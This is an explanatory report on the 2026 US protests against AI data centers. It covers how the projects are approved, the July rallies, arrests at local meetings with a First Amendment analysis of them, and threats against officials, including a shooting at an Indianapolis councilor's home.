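# Protests against AI data centers in the United States in 2026: the arrests, the public's views and the dispute over building

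## How data centers get approved and how the protests grew

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. An AI data center runs the chips that train and operate AI models. The industry calls the very large ones hyperscale data centers. In a July 2026 order, New York State set the threshold for these at 50 megawatts of electric power.

In 2026 local opposition to AI data centers in the United States became a national protest movement. By early August police had arrested at least 37 people, many of them at public meetings. *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers* (Martindale, 2026) put the total at almost 40. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Much of the conflict has taken place at town council and county board meetings, because one of those bodies usually has to vote before anyone can build.

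### Power, land and the rush to build

Developers describe a data center's size by the electricity it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW each). In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, the plan called for four buildings on 670 acres, just over a square mile, with an estimated demand of 3.5 GW. A proposal in Janesville, also in Wisconsin, calls for 11 buildings and 800 MW.

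S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) puts grid demand from all US data centers at 82.3 GW for 2026, up 28% in a year and more than double the level three years earlier. That total includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary computing as well as AI. The Port Washington campus's demand would equal about 4% of it.

Forecasts of data centers' power demand rose quickly as the proposals came in. In June 2025, 451 Research expected data centers to need 117.1 GW by 2030, and by December it expected about 167 GW. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers around the world, and developers looked for places where they could connect to power sooner. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) reported that this search took them to farming towns and growing suburbs. Many of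 those places had never planned for a data center, and some had no zoning at all.

Developers probably propose more data centers than anyone intends to finish. A developer may negotiate with three towns but build only one campus. Some apply for permits before they have a tenant, and others consider selling a site as soon as they have secured power for it. Residents who hear of a proposal can't easily tell which kind it is.

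### The path to approval

Approval procedures vary considerably between jurisdictions, but developers usually arrange power first. Anabel Sanford, of the firm Emmons & Oliver Resources, explained the sequence at a forum in November 2025, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *The Business of Building Data Centers*. The developer compares the cost of connecting to the grid in different places and joins a waiting list called the interconnection queue. The utility studies whether the new load would knock out power for others, whether it would require another substation, and who would pay for the substation.

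The next step is finding land, and sometimes a broker scouts the site. Wicks, who writes a newsletter on data center development, describes brokers who take an option on a parcel (the right to buy it later on agreed terms) and then offer it to data center companies. None of this ordinarily involves a public meeting.

Once a plan is about 30 percent designed, by Sanford's account, the developer takes it to the local economic development office, whose job is to bring in business and tax revenue. In some cases local officials sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal details of the project, often including the company behind it. Some local governments refuse these terms. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing whose it was, according to AI Now Institute's *Pre-Approval Transparency Mechanisms*, an advocacy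 guide for local governments. Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents about a data center project to be public 90 days before any public meeting.

People are angry by the time a project becomes public partly because it has been planned in private for so long. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a suburb of Duluth, state, county, city and utility officials knew for a year about a proposed campus several times larger than the Mall of America. Residents learned this only after an environmental group filed a public records request and the city released internal emails. Documents showing the extent of the project came out days before the city's rezoning vote in October 2025. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," a realtor who lives across the road from the site told Levy.

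Most residents first get to speak about a data center during the zoning process. If local rules already allow one on the land, the developer can build "by right," and staff approve the plans without a hearing. The construction software company Procore calls that route rare now, partly because a campus of dozens or hundreds of acres seldom fits existing rules. If the rules don't allow the project, the developer needs a special use permit or a rezoning, which changes what may be built on the land. Either one normally goes to a public hearing before a planning commission, the elected council or both. Residents may speak there, usually for a few minutes each, before the members vote.

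The developers of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, faced no rezoning hearing because the land already had industrial zoning, according to the consultancy MMCG Invest. The site covers 1,200 acres and has eight buildings, with 900 MW of computing equipment. Opponents of a similar project on farmland would have had at least one vote to contest.

Local governments have been ending by-right approval of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a 2026 guide for local officials, reviewed 42 local measures. Several, including ordinances in Fairfax and Loudoun counties in Virginia, replaced staff approval with a special permit and a hearing. Another 14 were moratoria, which temporarily halt permits or construction. The stated reason for these moratoria was nearly always that the zoning code did not mention data centers and officials needed time to write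 rules.

A government may negotiate the tax deal before the vote or alongside it. The deal is usually a tax abatement, which reduces or waives taxes to attract a project. Abilene gave up 85% of the property tax in return for $3.5 billion in investment and about 357 jobs. Some governments also negotiate a community benefits agreement, in which the developer promises money or public works. Residents may find it hard to see these contracts, let alone comment on them. The federation had to use public records requests to obtain most of the ten it compared. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington approved a measure that requires a public vote before the city can offer a data center developer any tax incentive.

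Town councils have little part in decisions about a data center's electricity contract. State regulators set or approve what utilities charge customers, and a growing number of states have large-load tariffs, which are special prices and contract terms meant to keep the costs of very big users off everyone else's bills. Virginia's regulators approved a new rate class of this kind in November 2025. S&P Global reported that the attorneys general of Arizona and Michigan challenged their own states' regulators, arguing that decisions about data centers and power prices were too closed to the public.

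State permits come late in the approval process. In Minnesota, Sanford said, a project may have to satisfy the health department on wells and drinking water, the Department of Natural Resources on how much water it takes, and the agriculture department on chemicals. Opponents who lose a zoning vote can still challenge the environmental review, which is why the Hermantown project was on hold at the start of 2026. They can also sue, claiming that a local government broke its own rules, and developers sue too.

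Voters cannot always overturn an approval at the ballot box. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, sought a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone that the county council had approved for data centers. The state's Supreme Court blocked the vote, holding that zoning ordinances there are not subject to referendum.

This sequence helps organizers. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication on protest movements, contrasts data centers with abstract climate targets because each data center needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and elected officials can refuse it. Campaigners therefore have a scheduled meeting to attend and a small number of people to persuade.

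### From zoning fights to a movement

Northern Virginia residents were contesting data centers long before the AI boom. Loudoun County's data centers date to AOL's arrival in 1997 and now fill more than 25 million square feet. One local nonprofit in the region, Save Prince William County, was still opposing them in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Elsewhere the disputes were scattered. Chandler, Arizona, passed one of the country's earlier data center zoning ordinances in 2022. Black environmental organizers had also worked on the issue for years before it drew national attention (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

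By the autumn of 2025, residents were crowding into local meetings about data centers. In Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, developers pulled a project from the October agenda after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half the city's budget. Higdon said messages from residents ran "999 to one against" and he was sure anyone who voted yes would have lost office. In December, residents of East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, packed a supervisors' meeting about a data center on the grounds of a former state hospital. By then, Microsoft had listed "community opposition" and local moratoria among its operational risks in a securities filing.

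People in these campaigns learned from one another. In Hermantown, opponents met through social media, then knocked on doors and put up yard signs. A commercial real estate broker told Levy that on seven or eight of his recent deals, opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up signs. The issue was also moving into state politics. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in November 2025 partly by talking about energy bills.

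In January 2026, hundreds of residents were turning out in rural Hanover County, Virginia, and a Wisconsin town was trying to remove its mayor over a data center approval, according to Connecticut Public's *People are protesting AI data centers, and it's scrambling political lines* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, had called for a national moratorium on construction. Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis were urging caution about AI and the companies behind it. Gizmodo reported that 49 states had local opposition groups by early 2026, citing a count by the research project Data Center Watch.

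Experienced organizers joined the protests. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, described a climate movement that had stalled nationally and was finding new energy in these local fights. One activist in the article had set up a group chat for data center opponents more than a year earlier, and by then it had about 350 members in 40 states.

Several local officials told the Federation of American Scientists in 2026 that public opposition had changed within the previous six to twelve months. People had earlier complained about noise or a building's distance from homes, but now they opposed data centers in general, whether or not there was a project nearby. One official thought the national movement was "largely misinformed or uninformed" and was spending most of the working day trying to establish shared facts.

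The federation's review lists 42 local measures, including 33 from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024. The federation doesn't claim the list is complete, so the exact ratio means little, but the increase is hard to doubt. On June 2, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in the city with 86% in favor, the first ban in the country to pass by popular vote. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on data center permits.

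### The rallies of July 18, 2026

The first coordinated national protest took place four days later. The group HumansFirst had announced it in June, with rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. By the day before the event, the list had grown to at least 125, and 142 protests ultimately took place in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18. Georgia had 11 and California eight.

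The crowds that were counted were small. About a dozen people came to each of the rallies in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas. Around 50 stood in heat above 100 degrees in California's Imperial County, where a proposed data center could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year. Some local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than they had expected, while a HumansFirst spokesman said the group was "thrilled." Nobody had a national total. If those three rallies were typical, the whole day drew a few thousand people, which is less impressive than its spread across 42 states.

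Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, incorporated HumansFirst in January 2026, and the center gave it a starting loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. HumansFirst launched in March with a left wing and a right wing. A month later it relaunched as a grassroots conservative group under Amy Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party, the populist movement of 2009. Kremer also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Reuters calls her a co-founder of HumansFirst, but Transformer describes her as a recruit.

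Some Trump allies call HumansFirst "astroturf," a front for wealthy donors. Their evidence is that the Center for AI Safety, which lent the group money, had received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that HumansFirst had taken no money from Moskovitz (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) is its main funder, reported that the group had not yet repaid the loan and that Kremer would not say how large it was.

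The rally in Kenilworth, New Jersey, suggests that the dispute matters less for judging the protesters than it might seem. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a data center planned by CoreWeave. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the rally, had already been fighting data centers at borough council meetings. She learned of Kremer's past from journalists on the day of the rally. Few of the others knew more about HumansFirst than its name. The national group had provided a date and publicity for people who already opposed data centers.

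The protesters did not all want the same policy. Those in Kenilworth wanted development stopped, but Kremer and some other organizers said they did not support moratoria like New York's (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*). Organizers' demands included open decision-making, protection of local resources, well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises.

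### From August to December 2026

Opponents of data centers then turned to elections. In August, William Lawrence, a climate organizer who had campaigned for a data center moratorium, won a Democratic primary for a US House seat in Michigan, as the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* reported. At the end of the month, Build American AI, an advocacy group that supports construction, opened a campaign in battleground states, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group cited Texas as one model, although Governor Greg Abbott had just paused new grid approvals there pending an audit.

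Earlier in the year, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local votes on data centers in four states. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, all proposing restrictions, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town sided with the data centers. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to impose a moratorium (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

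By November, activists in the United States and abroad were sharing tactics. *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (Sherlock, 2026) quoted a Spanish campaigner who described them as coordinated. On December 5, an international group of organizers published a call for joint protests, *Down With Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026). Their campaign, which has the same name, has scheduled the protests for the weekend of January 23 and 24, 2027.

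## The arrests of 2026: who was arrested, on what charges, and whether it was lawful

Martindale's figure of almost 40 arrests comes from a single count by the technology news site Futurism. Its article *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), published on August 3, counted at least 37 US arrests since January stemming from protests related to data centers. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026) repeated the number.

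In the best-documented cases, police arrested people who had broken a meeting's rules. A farmer in Oklahoma spoke past the time limit by less than a minute, a maintenance manager in Indiana refused to give his name, and a teacher in Kansas clapped. The First Amendment lets local governments set rules for their meetings, but it limits what the rules can be and when officials can remove someone. The time limit in Oklahoma was almost certainly lawful. The removal in Kansas is much more open to challenge, though a lawsuit over the arrest itself would be hard to win.

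### What the count includes

Wilkins counted another 12 cases in which police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers from confronting officials. He thought the real number was much higher, because such incidents are less likely than arrests to make the news. Futurism may have missed some arrests too, particularly in places with no local newspaper, so 37 is a minimum for the first seven months of the year.

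The 12 interventions are a loose category. Tom's Hardware gives the example of police intervening because a Utah senator slapped a phone out of the hand of a reporter covering protests against his business.

It's also unclear which arrests count as "stemming from protests." In Imperial County, California, sheriff's deputies arrested a 22-year-old on a felony charge for allegedly threatening a data center developer on Facebook, according to MCAC's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. A count of all arrests connected with data centers might include this case, though a count of people arrested for speaking at meetings would not.

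The tally covers only 2026, so it excludes three women whom police arrested in December 2025 at a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, during the dispute over the Vantage campus.

No newer national count seems to have replaced Futurism's, but in late September Gliha and Freeman (2026) were still reporting arrests of residents at public meetings, in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. In November 2026, Dutch police arrested hundreds of people over a single protest at a Microsoft site near Amsterdam, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. That is several times as many arrests as Futurism found in the whole United States in seven months.

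The people arrested in the US are hard to categorize. Wilkins mentions landowning farmers, physics teachers, suburban parents, and people of all ages from their twenties to retirement. He writes that all of them felt elected officials were putting technology companies ahead of constituents. That may well be true of the people who gave interviews, but it is a strong claim to make about all 37.

Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that most of the 37 were arrested for breaking "petty rules." The Oklahoma, Indiana and Kansas cases fit that description, but they may not be typical, because they became famous partly for how small the offenses were. A video of police carrying a teacher out of a meeting for clapping spreads more widely than news of a routine trespass arrest. Police also arrested Ismael Arvizu in Imperial County in April, and opponents of the University of Michigan's planned data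 center in Ypsilanti, where the charges were heavier than in the three cases below.

### Darren Blanchard in Claremore, Oklahoma

On February 17, more than 100 people came to Rogers State University in Claremore, near Tulsa, for a meeting about a data center proposed for the city's industrial park. City leaders said they wanted to clear up confusion about the project. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, was there to answer questions, and members of the public could each speak for three minutes.

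Darren Blanchard, a farmer, had already spoken at data center meetings elsewhere in the Tulsa area. According to OK Energy Today's *Data center opponent draws support after arrest for "speaking too long"*, he used his three minutes in Claremore to accuse the city manager, John Feary, of failing to comply with the state's Open Records Act. He also alleged that the Justice Department had sanctioned a company related to Beale for working with a Russian oligarch.

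Feary told Blanchard that his time was up. On the video, this happens about 15 seconds after the three minutes ended, according to Tom's Hardware. Blanchard replied that he still had several seconds left because applause had interrupted him, and he kept talking. About 30 seconds later someone said, "Please, take care of it," and two police officers approached him. Blanchard then went toward the front of the room and tried to hand papers to the councilors. By this timing, he was about 45 seconds over his limit when the officers approached. 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request* puts the overrun at 30 seconds.

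Officers led Blanchard out in handcuffs and booked him into the county jail. Police said he had refused to follow the rules after going over his time (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). Claremore charged him with trespassing, which generally means entering a place, or staying there after being told to leave, without the right to do so. The penalty is $200. He pleaded not guilty in a courtroom packed with his supporters and said he would fight the charge on free speech grounds.

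Trespassing is an awkward charge for what Blanchard did. He had as much right as anyone to be in the room, and speaking for too long doesn't by itself make a person a trespasser. The case may depend on whether someone with authority told him to leave the building, and whether he had a chance to go before the officers arrested him.

To prepare his defense, Blanchard's lawyers asked Claremore for police bodycam footage of the arrest and for records of earlier disturbances at public meetings. The city wanted $17,125.44, more than 85 times the penalty he was facing. Of that, $585 was for 15 hours of searching, and the rest was for lawyers to review 2,800 records and black out private information. Claremore's lawyers argued that the request was probably meant to take up the city's time and money and to generate bad publicity. Blanchard's lawyers said that they had narrowed their request and that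 the city had responded by raising its estimate.

The state attorney general's office sided with Blanchard. Anthony Sykes, an assistant attorney general, wrote that Claremore couldn't charge for searching because it had never posted the fee schedule that Oklahoma law requires. He also saw no need for a long review of the footage, since nobody at a crowded public meeting could reasonably expect privacy. By early September the video was ready to collect, and the city said the other records would follow soon.

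The records of earlier disturbances could be more useful to Blanchard than the video. If other speakers in Claremore went a minute over their time and weren't arrested, he would have evidence that the city treated him differently because of what he said.

### Pablo Payan in Hobart, Indiana

In May, the plan commission in Hobart, Indiana, held a public meeting about a planned Amazon data center. Pablo Payan, a 42-year-old maintenance manager from neighboring Merrillville, wanted to speak but would not give his name and address. The commission and the city's legal department refused to let him speak without them, according to Fox Chicago's *Video shows man removed, arrested at Indiana data center meeting*. Indiana law does not specifically require speakers to identify themselves, so Hobart was apparently relying on a rule of its own.

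Police began to escort Payan out. He says he asked the officers why they were removing him, and that they then arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. He called it "a flex of power" and said he thought the city wanted "to prove a point" and warn others that they could be arrested too.

A plan commission has some reason to ask who is speaking, since it may want to know whether the person lives in the city (Payan did not) or owns land near the site. The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but it has not decided whether people have a right to speak anonymously at a public meeting.

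Even if Hobart could deny Payan a turn to speak, it would have needed another reason to remove him from the room. Going back to his seat without speaking would not have disturbed anyone. Payan's account, if accurate, also undermines the trespass charge, because he was already leaving when he asked a question as police walked him to the door.

### Lux Claridge in Emporia, Kansas

Emporia is a city of about 25,000 people in eastern Kansas. Its leaders unveiled a proposed data center, the Flint Hills Digital Campus, on June 2, and the city commission voted unanimously the next day to annex 1,000 acres for it. These dates come from *Clap during a city meeting in Emporia* (McCoy, 2026), a commentary by a local journalist who harshly criticizes the commission. He reports that testimony at the hearings that followed ran about six to one against the project. The group Emporia Neighbors United petitioned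 for a ban on "high-impact data centers," and the county verified the petition's signatures on July 21.

The commission met the next morning to hear from residents and vote. During the meeting the audience was warned not to clap, snap their fingers or make rude comments, but accounts differ on who gave the warning. Straight Arrow's *High school teacher arrested at city meeting after clapping*, which is based partly on a review of the video, attributes it to Commissioner Monica Duncan. *Teacher Arrested for Clapping at Data Centre Meeting in US* (Carroll, 2026) attributes it to Mayor Becky Smith. McCoy reports that the commission also forbade people to wave their hands silently.

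Lux Claridge, a 37-year-old physics teacher at Emporia High School, had come to speak against the project and applauded another opponent. A commissioner asked the police chief to remove the next person who clapped. Claridge clapped again, and Smith told the police to act. In 404 Media's *Clapping Is a First Amendment Right*, an interview published the following week, Claridge argues that the right to speak includes a right to clap. Claridge told the officers much the same thing at the time, and said they would have to drag Claridge out.

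Claridge then went to the floor, and three officers, including the chief, carried the teacher from the room. Claridge's wife, Jessica Danford, had been on her way to the lectern for her own two minutes. She began to cry and begged the police not to hurt Claridge. The commission took a ten-minute break. Before the meeting ended, it approved the data center 5–0.

Police said they arrested Claridge in response to repeated disruption. According to their statement, reported by Salina Post (2026), the commission had verbally warned several people, but Claridge continued. Claridge was then told to leave and did not cooperate with the officers, who had to carry the teacher out. Police requested charges of disorderly conduct and interference with law enforcement. They held Claridge for eight hours, and Emporia Neighbors United raised $385 for the bond.

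When asked later why they hadn't left, Claridge told McCoy that the commission had no business banning applause. Both sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the commission could make the rule and whether it could remove someone for breaking it.

The city dropped its charges in August, before a September court date, and passed the file to the county. Claridge told 404 Media they were "in the clear unless the county is feeling froggy" (*Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*). Because the city dropped the case, no judge ruled on whether clapping at the meeting was a crime.

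Emporia's commissioners, who had received death threats, held their two regular August meetings online and took no public comment. At the first, on August 5, they voted 5–0 to send the petition for a ban to a judge, according to 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026). Smith said she wanted an outside decision so that nobody could sue the city later. McCoy saw this as an attempt to block a vote on the ban, since Kansas courts have thrown out petitions on matters they consider administrative. Claridge, who watched the meeting from a protest outside the municipal auditorium, thought it made sense to meet online but could not understand why the commission had ended public comment.

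KSHB reported that a county court then ordered the question onto the November ballot, but that the ban would still have to survive a legal review. The Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026) reports that Harwood, North Dakota, was the only town to side with data centers in November's local votes. If Emporia's question was among those votes, the city's voters rejected what their commissioners had unanimously supported. One commissioner is separately suing two of the campaigners to block a petition for a recall election.

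### What the First Amendment allows at a public meeting

Nobody has a constitutional right to a public comment period, the part of a local government meeting when residents may speak. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen to the public. Some states require a comment period, but Kansas doesn't. Even McCoy accepts that Emporia broke no law when it suspended public comment in August.

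Once a local government invites comment, the First Amendment limits how it can treat the people who turn up. Courts generally regard the comment period as a limited public forum, a place the government has opened for certain speakers or subjects. Officials have more freedom to restrict speech there than in a park or on a sidewalk, but their rules must be reasonable given the meeting's purpose and viewpoint neutral, meaning they can't favor one side of an argument. For example, a planning commission holding a hearing on a data center can refuse to hear about foreign policy, but it can't let the data center's supporters speak and then cut off its opponents.

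Time limits easily meet this standard. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and Kansas, upheld a three-minute limit at an Oklahoma city council meeting in *Shero v. City of Grove* (2007). Blanchard is therefore unlikely to succeed in challenging Claremore's limit.

Blanchard has a better argument about how the city enforced the time limit. He had just accused the official who called time of breaking the law, and applause had used up some of his three minutes. If Claremore normally lets people finish their point, stopping Blanchard could amount to viewpoint discrimination even though the rule is neutral. But the city manager did warn him, and he went on talking for about half a minute.

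Rules about tone are much harder to defend. People criticizing officials are far more likely to break a ban on rude remarks than people praising them, even if the ban looks neutral. In *Ison v. Madison Local School District* (2021), the Sixth Circuit struck down an Ohio school board's ban on "abusive," "personally directed" and "antagonistic" comments for this reason. In *Acosta v. City of Costa Mesa* (2013), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California city's ban on "insolent" remarks because it covered speech that didn't disrupt anything.

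The best-known case on removing people from public meetings is *Norse v. City of Santa Cruz*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010. Robert Norse gave a silent Nazi salute at a 2002 council meeting after the mayor cut off another speaker. A councilman took offense, the mayor ordered Norse to leave, and police arrested him when he refused.

Santa Cruz argued that a city could define a disturbance however it chose. The court disagreed: "Actual disruption means actual disruption." Under *Norse*, officials can eject a person only for actually interfering with the meeting, not for making a gesture that they find offensive or that technically breaks a rule of decorum. But the ruling only gave Norse the right to a trial, and in 2012 a jury sided with the city.

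In *White v. City of Norwalk* (1990), which *Norse* builds on, the Ninth Circuit accepted that people can disrupt a council meeting just by speaking for too long or repeating themselves, because the council has other business to get through. That reasoning supports Claremore more than Blanchard, but it has little force once a meeting is over. In Texas, police arrested a man in his driveway a week after he had said "bullshit" at a city meeting, according to 404 Media. By then, an arrest wasn't needed to restore order.

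Ninth Circuit decisions such as *Norse* bind federal courts in California but not those in Kansas, Oklahoma or Indiana, though judges in those states may find *Norse* persuasive.

### Whether Emporia could remove Claridge for clapping

The city's best argument is that applause takes time away from other people. Speakers in Emporia had two minutes each, and Blanchard complained in Claremore that applause had used up part of his three minutes. Applause can also intimidate. Opponents of the project greatly outnumbered supporters in the room, and someone who wanted to speak in favor might have hesitated after hearing the other side applauded every two minutes.

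A ban on clapping also applies to both sides. The ban affected opponents in Emporia more because they had many more speeches to applaud, but the Supreme Court held in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) that a neutral law doesn't stop being neutral just because it affects some kinds of speech more than others. The commission also gave warnings first, and Claridge kept clapping after hearing at least one.

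Claridge can answer that a few seconds of applause between speakers doesn't delay a meeting. Under *Norse*, the city would have to show that the clapping actually interfered with the meeting, not just that Claridge broke an announced rule. The removal caused a ten-minute break and left the next speaker in tears. Claridge also lost the chance to speak, which is a severe penalty for applauding someone else.

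The rest of the commission's warning also helps Claridge's case. Silent waving takes no one's speaking time, and banning it suggests that the commissioners were more concerned with stopping residents from showing what they thought than with preventing noise. The ban on rude comments has the same problem as the school board's rule in *Ison*.

A court would probably uphold the rule against clapping and reject the rules against waving and rude comments. Whether the removal was lawful is harder to predict and depends largely on when Claridge clapped. If the applause repeatedly cut into people's two minutes, many judges would accept that it was disruptive. But in McCoy's description of the video, the mayor called in the police while Danford was still walking to the lectern, which suggests that the applause was not disruptive. If the rest of the morning was similar, the removal was probably unlawful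 under the standard in *Norse*, though a judge in Kansas would first have to decide whether to adopt that standard.

### Why it would be hard to sue over the arrest

A person who thinks officials ordered their arrest to punish speech can sue for retaliatory arrest. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such a claim usually fails if the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person had committed a crime.

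Russell Bartlett was arrested at a winter sports festival in Alaska. He said a state trooper told him, "bet you wish you would have talked to me now," which suggested that the trooper was punishing him for refusing to speak to him earlier. The justices still ruled against Bartlett because the troopers had probable cause. They reasoned that police often have legitimate reasons to consider what a person says, so it is hard to tell afterward whether the person's words or conduct led to the arrest.

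Police in Emporia likely had probable cause to arrest Claridge, a teacher. In Kansas, disorderly conduct includes disturbing a lawful meeting. The second charge, interference with law enforcement, covers obstructing an officer's official duties, and Claridge had refused to walk out. Officers who had heard the warnings and the mayor's order could reasonably have believed that Claridge had committed both offenses, even if a trial would have ended in acquittal.

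Under the one exception in *Nieves*, a person can still sue by producing objective evidence that police don't normally arrest people who do the same thing without the same kind of speech. The Court used the example of jaywalking, which is common and rarely leads to an arrest. If police arrest a jaywalker who has been complaining loudly about the police, probable cause shouldn't end the case.

The Court made that exception easier to use in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). Sylvia Gonzalez, a 72-year-old council member in Castle Hills, Texas, had helped organize a petition to remove the city manager. After she put the petition in her own binder at a meeting, apparently by mistake, police arrested her for tampering with a government record. Her lawyers reviewed ten years of local cases and found nobody charged for anything similar. A lower court had required examples of people who did the same thing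 and were not arrested. The Supreme Court said this was too strict and that her lawyers' review counted as evidence.

Claridge could try the same approach. People often clap at city meetings for award winners and retiring employees. If Emporia had never arrested anyone for clapping before, that would be evidence of retaliation. Showing that other opponents of the data center clapped on July 22 and only received warnings would help less, because they were expressing the same opinion as Claridge. The city would answer that no one in those earlier cases kept clapping after being told to stop. Blanchard needs similar evidence, which is why his lawyers wanted records of earlier disturbances in Claremore.

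A person arrested with probable cause may also have a retaliation claim, but must prove that the city itself planned to retaliate. Fane Lozman, a resident of Riviera Beach, Florida, had campaigned against a plan to redevelop the marina and had sued the city over a meeting. In a closed session, a council member suggested that the city should intimidate him. Five months later, police arrested him at the lectern during public comment when he refused to stop speaking. Lozman conceded that they had probable cause, but in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2018), the Supreme Court let his suit continue because he claimed that the arrest was part of an official plan to punish him for his earlier lawsuit and criticism.

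Emporia's commission set the rule on clapping and the mayor ordered the removal, so Claridge could plausibly argue that the city was responsible. A plan to target Claridge would be much harder to prove. The county had verified the petition for a ban only the day before, which gave the commissioners a reason to be annoyed with their opponents in general, but to use *Lozman*, Claridge would need evidence that they had singled out Claridge in advance.

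A lawsuit over the removal and the rules would avoid much of this difficulty, because probable cause for an arrest doesn't settle whether Emporia could stop people from clapping or waving at all. The individual officers would probably still not have to pay damages. They could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier decisions clearly established that their conduct was illegal, and there is little case law on applause. Cities can't claim that immunity, so Claridge's best chance would be to sue Emporia itself.

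## Threats against officials and police monitoring of opponents

Emporia's commissioners held their August meetings online because of threats, and officials elsewhere also received threats. In April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center. In September Gliha and Freeman reported threats to local officials and arrests at public meetings, and described growing concern about political violence. Police intelligence analysts had been collecting data center opponents' social media posts since at least December 2025.

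Extremism researchers see the shooting as a reason for closer monitoring. Civil liberties lawyers, and commentators on both the left and the right, object that police are treating lawful speech as a warning sign of terrorism. The violence so far gives police good reason to investigate anyone who threatens a particular person or place, but much less reason to monitor people because they oppose data centers, as most Americans do.

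### The shooting in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson, a Democrat, is in his third term on the Indianapolis City-County Council. On April 1 he spoke at a Metropolitan Development Commission hearing in favor of a data center that the developer Metrobloks wanted to build in his own neighborhood, Martindale-Brightwood. He said construction would support about 300 jobs over three years. The crowd booed him, and when someone asked opponents to stand, most of the room did. The commission approved the project, and the rezoning went to the council, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

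Early the following Monday, someone fired at Gibson's door and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a plastic bag. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, but the shots hit neither of them. Gibson told reporters that some bullets landed near where the two had played hours before.

Gibson's two accounts of the night differ slightly. In a statement that day, he said the gunfire woke them both and he ran to his son. Moneywise's *Indianapolis city councillor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that he told the newspaper IndyStar he heard loud bangs close to 1 a.m., went back to bed and found the bullet holes after going to the gym in the morning. Officers did not come until about 9 a.m.

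Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident," and the FBI joined the investigation. They had made no arrests by that Thursday, and press accounts in June still named no suspect. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) described the note as the only immediate sign of a motive. Without a suspect, the public can't know whether the shooter had ever attended a meeting or joined a group. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, one of the neighborhood groups fighting the project, condemned the shooting the same day and denied any involvement.

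Opposition had been widespread across Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, but had never turned violent before the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Some opponents elsewhere welcomed the attack. Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* described a Facebook group, "Say NO to Data Centers," in which most comments endorsed it. The top comment, which began "Good. They should be afraid," had almost 640 likes.

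Gibson kept supporting the data center, which eventually won approval, WRTV reported. In late May the council's ethics committee voted 4–1 to stop requiring councilors to list their home addresses on public disclosure forms. They would still have to give a business address, according to WFYI (2026).

### Other threats and plots

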